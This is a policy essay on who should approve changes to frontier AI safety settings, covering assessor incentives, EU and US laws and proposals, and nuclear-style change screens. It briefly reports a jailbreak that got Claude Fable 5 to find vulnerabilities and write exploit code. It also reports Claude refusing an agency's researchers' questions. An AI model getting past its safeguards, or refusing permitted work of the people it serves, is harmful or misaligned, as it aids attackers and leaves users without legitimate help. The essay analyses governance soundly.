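- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the 20% chance but not which plants the agency would visit.
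- From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if the repeat readings showed that they had reported accurately.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were probably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than very low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a fall of 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

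The plants under the new system also polluted less. The researchers measured pollution at every plant in the experiment about six months after the last audit visit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in these plants than in the others, a modest difference compared with the usual variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

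### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that an auditor's honesty can depend on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. Gujarat already had safeguards that people often propose for AI assessors, such as certification and limits on how long an auditor can keep a client, but false reporting was still widespread while plants could choose their auditors. AI developers could instead pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire assessors and assign them to companies.

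Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat, where hundreds of plants needed much the same measurements and many audit teams could take them. Frontier AI has few developers and few qualified assessors, and the assessors often do different kinds of work. A fund could hardly send Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, to do METR's work. Developers may also object to an assessor who recently examined a rival's unreleased model. The fund could let a developer reject an assessor for a specific conflict of interest but still make the final choice itself.

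Rechecking would work for some AI assessments. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an assessor's tests on a biology filter and compare the catch rates. Repeating tests could not show whether the filter raised the chance of a catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.1%, because no test measures that chance. Paying assessors for accuracy would therefore reward good measurement, but not directly reward good judgement about rare disasters.

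Some of Gujarat's auditors apparently reported numbers they had never measured, and stopped when somebody might check. The threat of a check may not correct an assessor who sincerely underestimates a risk, because that assessor doesn't know the report is wrong. In the negotiation experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents remained biased even when they earned a fixed fee and a bonus for accuracy. Paying assessors from a common fund would remove their financial reason to please a developer, but perhaps not the sympathy that develops when people work together for months.

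Gujarat's pollution auditors had no veto either. They reported to a regulator that could fine a plant, close it, or have its water and electricity cut off. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants cut pollution most. Truthful audits of AI developers may have less effect if only the developer's own board can act on them.

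### Payment, staff and liability

The accord doesn't specify who should pay assessors, and developers normally do. Even if a developer pays the same fee whatever the assessor finds, it can decide not to hire that assessor again. Suppose an assessor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects the work to last five years. If vetoing a change at the start carries a 30% chance of losing that work, the veto costs the assessor about $3 million on average. Approving the change costs the assessor nothing unless the change causes harm and somebody traces the harm back to the change.

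The chance that a client will buy the company and make them rich may tempt an assessor's owners more than fees do. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry, and that auditors use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

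Sharing an office creates a different kind of dependence. Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors come to think of the staff as friends, which makes it harder to criticise them. He also argues that auditors can't work without access to people, so no arrangement fully solves the problem. An assessor could reduce it by sending new people every few months and having a colleague who never visits the company sign the final report.

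Assessors are also short of people. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated heavily to AI agents, which they described as much less reliable than human researchers. Apollo's team of six would still struggle to approve routine changes. If a review took two people three days, six people doing nothing else could finish five reviews a week. A developer that made twenty changes a week would have to wait or exempt most of them from review. An outside veto is therefore practical only for a small number of important changes.

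Legal liability could push an assessor toward either approving or refusing changes. If a developer could sue over a change that was wrongly blocked, a small nonprofit assessor would hesitate to refuse anything valuable. If victims could sue an assessor that had approved a change, the assessor would tend to refuse whenever it had doubts, because it would share the blame for a disaster but gain nothing from a more useful product. It also couldn't pay for a disaster that cost billions.

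Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, provided this leaves no gap in liability. A contract could help by barring the developer from suing an assessor who refuses approval in good faith. The developer should remain liable for harm its product causes, since otherwise it could use the assessor's approval to avoid responsibility.

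### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees may worry about the consequences. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

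Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get it removed.

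OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said that many of its researchers worked productively with outside organisations. They declined to discuss details because the company generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

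If OpenAI's account is right, the company was enforcing a rule that any developer needs, because staff shouldn't be free to tell a visiting assessor whatever they like. But other employees, who can't see the evidence either, may still decide that talking to assessors is risky. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who isn't on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI's involvement. Employees with something awkward to report are the most likely to stay silent. A developer could reassure them by writing down exactly what staff may tell an assessor and letting the assessor hear warnings in confidence.

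Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November, but acknowledged that the agreement's scope was narrower than METR had proposed. An assessor that needs a developer's permission for its next project has a reason to avoid conflict during the current one, even if the developer never threatens it.

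### Audit laws in Illinois and California

In 2026, the Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large AI developers to undergo third-party audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to do so, and reports that it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

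According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a qualifying developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety.

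Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other apart from the audit fee. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, adds that the fee could not depend on the result and that the developer would have to give the auditor reasonably necessary access. The auditor reports whether the developer complied and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must publish a high-level summary of the report within 30 days of receiving it and give the full report to the state's emergency management agency or attorney general on request, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

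None of these law firms describes the auditor having power to block a change. An annual audit could come many months after a developer had relaxed a filter. The audit would reveal the change if it breached the developer's published safety framework, but probably not if the developer had first amended the framework to allow it. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

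California legislators introduced two related bills in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private organisations designated by the state certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification would have been voluntary, so an organisation could deny a developer this protection by withholding certification, but could not stop a release. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. It would not have given auditors a veto over the systems they examined.

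A developer could grant an assessor a veto by contract without waiting for a law. It could set its servers to load a looser biology filter only after the assessor had approved the change with a digital key. To stop the developer from replacing an assessor that withheld approval, the contract could run for several years and let only the board's safety committee end it early. The contract could also let the committee overrule a refusal, as long as the committee gave its reasons in writing and the assessor was free to publish its objection.

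## Regulators and governments as approvers

A developer that gives an assessor a veto by contract can let the contract expire. Statutory powers last until legislators change them, and they also bind the developer's rivals. But governments in Europe and the United States have mostly asked developers for documents, and few laws there let a public body refuse a release or a change to a safety setting. In 2026 the US government twice used laws written for other purposes to act against a developer over its safeguards. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the military's use of a model, and the Commerce Department wanted a stricter filter.

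### Four powers over a change

A public body could have any of four powers over a change such as the looser biology filter, which would catch 85 of every 100 dangerous requests instead of 95. They run from weakest to strongest:

- *Notice.* The developer must tell the regulator about the change, before or after making it.
- *Notice with a waiting period.* The developer announces the change and waits, perhaps for 30 days. If the regulator hasn't objected by then, the change goes ahead.
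- *Prior approval.* The old filter stays until the regulator consents.
- *An order to stop or withdraw.* The regulator can make the developer restore the old filter or take the product off the market.

If a regulator is too busy to respond, a change goes ahead under a waiting period but is blocked under prior approval. An order to stop can do the most damage to a developer because it affects products that people already use. But the regulator must first discover the problem and, in most legal systems, justify the order. An overworked agency that can only issue orders may therefore prevent fewer bad changes than one that must approve changes in advance.

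### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need permission to release the model.

The Commission can act afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself and then, under Article 93, "request" that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also request specific mitigations under the same article. For example, it could ask the developer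 to tighten a filter without withdrawing the model.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, deals more directly with later changes. A developer that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, and OpenAI has committed to doing this. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before putting the changed model on the market.

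How far this rule covers the biology filter depends on what the developer wrote. If the report relied on the filter catching at least 90% of dangerous requests, a fall to 85% clearly undermines the report. If the report mentioned only "a classifier that blocks dangerous requests", the developer can more easily conclude that nothing material has changed. It could also argue that a filter is separate software, so relaxing it doesn't change "the model" and the report can follow later. The developer makes these judgements first. For most changes of setting, the AI Office receives an update under the Code, but its approval isn't required.

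### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a report on the model. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

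The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the reasoning behind California's law. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting leaves people unprotected. The state therefore trusts developers to design their own precautions, and uses the evidence they disclose to check their claims and write better rules later.

The law leaves a gap for changes to settings, similar to Europe's. The developer's framework must explain how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, so the company sets its own test. If it relaxes a filter and the change doesn't meet that test, it doesn't have to notify anyone. But if the company promised a particular catch rate in its framework, it can't fall below that rate without breaking the law or publicly amending the framework.

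New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that prohibition. Even the original version would have left the first decision to the developer, because it did not require anyone to approve a model before release.

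### The voluntary US review

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the order's approach as voluntary preclearance. OpenAI agreed the same week to let the government review its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for much of the testing.

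On paper, a developer can decline a voluntary review. Yet *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, before their wider release in July, as "government-mandated". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout to vetted partners. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI has a reason to describe this practice harshly, because it wants Congress to replace it with ARI's own plan.

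A company that sells to the government and has seen a rival's model suspended may treat a government request as an order. The review then works much like prior approval, but without published criteria, a deadline or an obvious way to appeal.

### Federal proposals

OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI have each proposed a federal law, and they disagree about whether an evaluator should be able to stop a release.

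OpenAI's blueprint, published in June 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend mitigations but couldn't approve or block anything. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks.

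Khan argues that this makes the mandatory evaluation closer to an advisory one. The evaluation would still create a public record, and a developer that ignored a warning could face liability later. Khan thinks this would work for most of the framework but is weakest for catastrophes, which neither disclosure nor liability can undo. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer receives permission automatically, so the check disappears when the agency is busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. She also warns against overriding state laws before the federal tests exist, because developers could then face neither.

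Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, is modeled on aviation regulation. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

ARI proposes minimum federal standards, government examiners at every large developer, and an emergency power that also covers development and internal use. The power would let named senior officials halt an activity, order a specific mitigation or recall a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

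| Rule or proposal | Status | Strongest public power | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; signing the Code is voluntary | Request withdrawal, backed by fines | Updated report if a change undermines the case for the model |
| California SB 53 | In force | Penalties for breaking disclosure duties | New report for a substantially modified model |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Penalties for breaking disclosure duties | Similar to California |
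| US review under the June order | Voluntary | Early testing and informal requests | Depends largely on what each developer agrees to |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | Compulsory evaluation without a veto | New evaluation above set thresholds |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Block or reverse a deployment | Government could reverse a deployment that failed its tests |
| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | Emergency halt or recall, subject to a court | Government could order specific mitigations |

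In June, US Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It overlaps with OpenAI's plan on incident reporting. A discussion draft comes before a formal bill, so it has no legal force.

### The case for prior approval

A regulator whose job is to protect people outside the company should count all the expected harm from loosening a safety filter, whereas the developer has a selfish reason to count only the harm it would suffer itself. The regulator can also refuse a change before it does harm, while fines and lawsuits come afterward.

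*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds three reasons to regulate frontier models in particular: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and capabilities can spread quickly to other people. The paper recommends safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences to deploy frontier models. It also recommends that developers keep monitoring a model after release, when most changes to safety settings happen, and respond to what they learn.

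A common rule also helps developers that want to be careful. If every developer needed a regulator's consent to weaken a biological filter, a cautious company would have much less reason to fear losing customers to a reckless one. It would also have much less reason to rely on a clause about rivals, like those OpenAI and Anthropic have written. The rule would cover only companies within the regulator's reach, so it would do little about a foreign rival or a model whose weights anyone can download.

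Government approval would also give the public some say. OpenAI argues in its own blueprint that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI innovation. That is hard to reconcile with an evaluator that can't refuse a release. OpenAI would presumably answer that legislators can set the rules without an official approving each product. That works only if the rules are precise enough to settle most cases, and so far they contain terms such as "severe risk" that, as Khan points out, the blueprint never defines.

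The comparison with medicines shows both the appeal and the difficulties of prior approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend at least partly on them. The company has to produce evidence before it can sell its product, and weak evidence counts against the company. Under a disclosure law, by contrast, a developer can report that its tests were inconclusive and release the model anyway.

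Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI, because regulators would struggle to define the product, judge harms of unknown probability, deal with risks that spread beyond the user, and divide responsibility among the many companies involved. Safety settings make the product especially hard to define. A tablet stays the same from month to month, but within a month a chatbot's developer may change its system prompt, tighten its cyber filter and loosen its biology filter, while thousands of other companies add prompts of their own. An approval would have to specify which of these features it covers.

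### Staff, deadlines and secrecy

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If each makes four major releases a year, and each release takes 200 staff days to evaluate, a regulator could do the work with about 18 full-time staff. If each developer also makes twenty changes to its safety settings a week, and each change takes two people three days to review, the regulator would need 120 more full-time staff.

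Money might be a smaller obstacle than staffing. At $400,000 a person, those reviewers would cost $48 million a year, about half the $100 million a year that Khan estimates the House draft implies for CAISI. She considers expert staff and classified computing facilities the main constraint, rather than computing power for the tests. The people who can judge biological classifiers mostly work for the companies that build them, at salaries governments can rarely match.

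If a regulator is short of staff, the rule for missed deadlines determines what happens to many applications. Suppose the regulator can finish three evaluations in the permitted time and developers submit five models that month. Two could go on sale without a finished evaluation under OpenAI's blueprint, while strict prior approval would make two wait, even if one was safer than the model it replaced. Extending the deadline would reduce the number of models sold without a finished evaluation, but it wouldn't end the waits if the shortage lasted.

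Secret intelligence can make government approval better informed but harder to challenge. Officials may know that a terrorist group is looking for a particular kind of help, which no developer or private assessor could tell them. Khan notes that the clearances and channels needed to bring such intelligence into CAISI's evaluations don't yet exist. Even if they did, a developer might not be able to understand why its change was refused, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence was strong.

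### Capture and blame

*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees. In frontier AI, much of the expertise a regulator needs is inside the companies it would regulate. Khan worries most about capture of the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its measurements of AI-driven AI research with developers, using figures they supply. Whoever shapes the test largely determines what counts as dangerous, even if an independent agency publishes it. She recommends published methods, independent validation and a public body that keeps the final say over the text.

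The pool of experts is small enough that people will move between regulators and AI companies. Among the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, which advises on how to carry out California's law, one has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, one has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but a regulator that hired from this pool would need rules on when staff must recuse themselves and how long they must wait before changing sides. OpenAI's proposal doesn't mention such rules.

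Regulatory capture can also protect large developers from smaller competitors. A start-up may run out of money during a long application that a company with thousands of staff can afford. Requiring approval only for the most capable models helps, but a growing company still faces the full cost once its models cross the threshold.

Prior approval may make the regulator too cautious instead. The hypothetical change described earlier was worth $20 million to the developer and $90 million to scientists, against an expected loss of $100 million, so it is worth making. But officials, like an assessor that victims could sue, get blamed for a disaster and get little credit for a more useful product. A regulator that counted all of the harm but only half of the benefit would compare $55 million with $100 million and refuse the change.

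A developer may use the approval as a defence. Whether the defence succeeds depends heavily on the statute, as American law on medical products shows. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred a patient's claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that federal approval of a drug's label didn't bar such a claim. If approval under an AI law barred claims, a developer would have less reason to look for dangers that the regulator had missed. OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors", but Khan notes that it leaves open whether compliance would protect a company in court or merely count as evidence of care. Legislators could avoid the problem by stating that approval never replaces the developer's duty of care.

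### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could withdraw a frontier model without any AI law. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stricter filters, went to the general public.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order under export-control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

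The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

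Anthropic reports that the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups. It also reports that CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, tested both the original and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the officials who issued the order either disagreed with their department's own testers or didn't consult them in time. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share.

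The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had worked with officials on a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Public access returned the next day. In effect, officials had made the model's return depend on a tighter setting, which also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish", according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus replied that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it. Girnus has a point, since Anthropic had argued that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. That is a reason to let officials inspect the safeguards, but it doesn't establish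 that this technique justified a shutdown.

Export controls were poorly suited to the problem because they restrict who may use a product, while the government was concerned about a weakness in a filter that any user might exploit. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act would have let the Commission ask for a better filter directly, once an evaluation had raised a serious concern. ARI's proposal would also have allowed a specific mitigation, and its 72-hour limit would have required the government to go to court by Monday evening. The actual order lasted 18 days without Anthropic having to defend the model before a judge or the government having to defend its reasons.

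Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale scores how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale could make an official's decision more predictable. But developers and their business partners are writing it, which could give them the kind of influence over tests that worries Khan.

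### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Fable 5 order pushed Anthropic to tighten its safeguards. Four months earlier, another part of the same government, the Pentagon (officially the Department of War since 2025), had pushed Anthropic to loosen them. The Pentagon was a customer and, like other customers, wanted a product with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February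 to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The government responded on 27 February, when President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. On 3 March he issued formal determinations under two statutes on security risks in government purchasing.

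A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while a private supplier doesn't. A commander also needs to know that a tool won't refuse an order in the middle of an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

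If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the two prohibitions would have barely limited it in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who should decide. The Pentagon could have bought another company's model on the terms it preferred. Declaring Anthropic a security risk went further, because it threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors.

Two courts reached different results. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) opens by describing the government's evidence as "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found the designation invalid under the first statute. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the military use of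 AI.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. The Secretary's decision only had to be reasonable, and the majority resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because of national security. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority thought it was reasonable to fear a refusal during combat. It also held that the statute didn't require Anthropic to have acted maliciously, but the dissenting judge disagreed. The majority found that Anthropic's public statements had not caused the designation,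 which is hard to reconcile with the California ruling.

The ruling matters beyond military contracts because its reasoning could let an agency treat a developer's ability to maintain a model's safeguards as a security risk in itself. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer can send updates to its models, and must be able to in order to repair a weak filter.

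Seventeen former national security officials made a related objection in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued Hegseth announced the decision before completing the required procedure. They also warned that developers can't keep safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

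On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until the full court acts, the September decision stands, and the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its supply chain.

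The two episodes are consistent, because a government can sensibly want strict limits on what the public does with a model and loose limits on its own use. But such a government has a conflict of interest, just as a developer does. If the same administration held an approval right over releases, it could delay a company's new model until the company dropped a contract term that the military disliked. Nobody has shown that officials made such a link in the Fable 5 case, although Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment.

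A statute could reduce this danger by giving the approval right to an agency whose head the president can't dismiss at will, though US courts have recently become less willing to protect such officials. It could require written reasons and quick review by a judge. It could also limit the agency to refusing changes that loosen safety settings or ordering tighter ones, with no power to make a developer remove a safeguard. This limit wouldn't stop the Pentagon from choosing another supplier, but it would keep the government from using the approval process to obtain weaker safeguards.

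### Releases and changes of setting

Most laws and proposals focus on model releases. Developers plan these for months and announce them publicly a few times a year, so a regulator knows when its decision is due and what product it must judge. But a change to a filter's threshold might go unnoticed outside the company, so even a regulator with full power to refuse such changes could go years without hearing of one.

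Changes also differ in how easily a mistaken approval can be reversed. No regulator can recall copies of a model's weights once a developer has published them, but if the developer loosens a filter by mistake, staff can restore the old threshold within minutes of discovering the problem. For many settings changes, it may therefore be enough for regulators to have early notice and the power to stop a change quickly, while a release of weights calls for consent in advance. Restoring a setting quickly helps only if somebody notices the harm in time, and it cannot take back dangerous instructions that someone has already obtained.

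If a regulator approves only a model's release, the developer could submit the model with a strict biology filter, obtain consent, and relax the filter a month later. OpenAI's blueprint addresses part of this problem by calling for clear thresholds at which a later version needs a new evaluation. But relaxing the filter would not cross a threshold based only on the model's capabilities, because the model itself would be unchanged. The regulator would have to approve the filter's performance too, for example by consenting to the release on condition that the filter continues to catch at least 90% of dangerous requests.

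The Fable 5 case left this question open. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response for the government to test. It has also said it will refine the new classifier to block fewer harmless requests. It could do this by making the classifier more accurate or by loosening the threshold, which would again let some dangerous requests through. Neither of Anthropic's public accounts mentions a duty to ask the government before making that change.

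## Sorting changes by who must approve them

A regulator can't review every change to a filter, but if it approves only the initial release, the company can weaken the filter later. US regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft face the same problem because companies keep changing things that people's lives depend on. These regulators let companies make many of the decisions themselves and concentrate on the rest. An AI developer could sort its changes in a similar way with a *change screen*, a written test for deciding which approvals a proposed change needs.

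### Nuclear power

The operator of a US nuclear plant gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report that describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and how the equipment would handle them. The operator keeps the report up to date and compares each proposed change with it. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), governs that comparison.

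The operator needs the NRC's approval if a change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. Otherwise the operator can make the change without approval. The table combines the eight criteria into five and gives an invented AI equivalent for each.

| Change that needs the NRC's prior approval | Rough equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| More than a minimal increase in how often an accident happens, or in how likely safety equipment is to malfunction | The biology filter misses more dangerous requests |
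| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident or malfunction | People who get past the filter get better help, because a stronger model is behind it |
| The possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result | A chatbot that could only answer questions can now run code |
| Exceeding or altering a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | The filter catches fewer dangerous requests than the developer promised |
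| Departing from the method of analysis in the safety report | The developer replaces the test that measures the filter |

An operator that decides it doesn't need approval must still write down why. It keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and sends the NRC a summary of all of them at least every 24 months. An inspector can therefore check the decision years later.

The NRC adopted the current criteria in 1999 because operators had applied the earlier ones inconsistently. The rule still doesn't define "minimal" numerically, so two careful engineers could disagree about the same change to a pump.

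The criterion on methods deals with a less obvious problem, misleading comparisons. In 1997 the NRC's staff concluded that an operator judging a change must analyse the plant before and after it with the same valid method. An AI developer could easily make the mistake of comparing results from different methods. Suppose its old filter caught 95% of dangerous requests on last year's test, and its new filter catches 95% on a new test. If the new test is easier, the new filter might catch only 85% on last year's test. Somebody who compared the two 95% figures would conclude that the new filter was as good as the old one.

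Small changes can also add up. Section 50.59 compares each change with a safety report that includes the changes the operator has already made under the rule. If an AI developer copied this and treated a fall of one percentage point as minimal, ten changes could take its filter from 95% to 85% without anyone's approval. Fixed limits on their barriers give nuclear plants some protection against this. An AI developer could get similar protection by comparing every change with the last figure that an outsider approved.

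In July 2026 the NRC proposed to relax the rule in two ways, described in its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. First, operators could use the estimated yearly chances of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material to show that a change made accidents or malfunctions only minimally more likely. They would need a risk model the NRC had already accepted, and the change would have to preserve the plant's safety margins and layers of protection. Second, operators could switch to a new method of analysis without asking the NRC, as long as it had approved their process for checking such methods.

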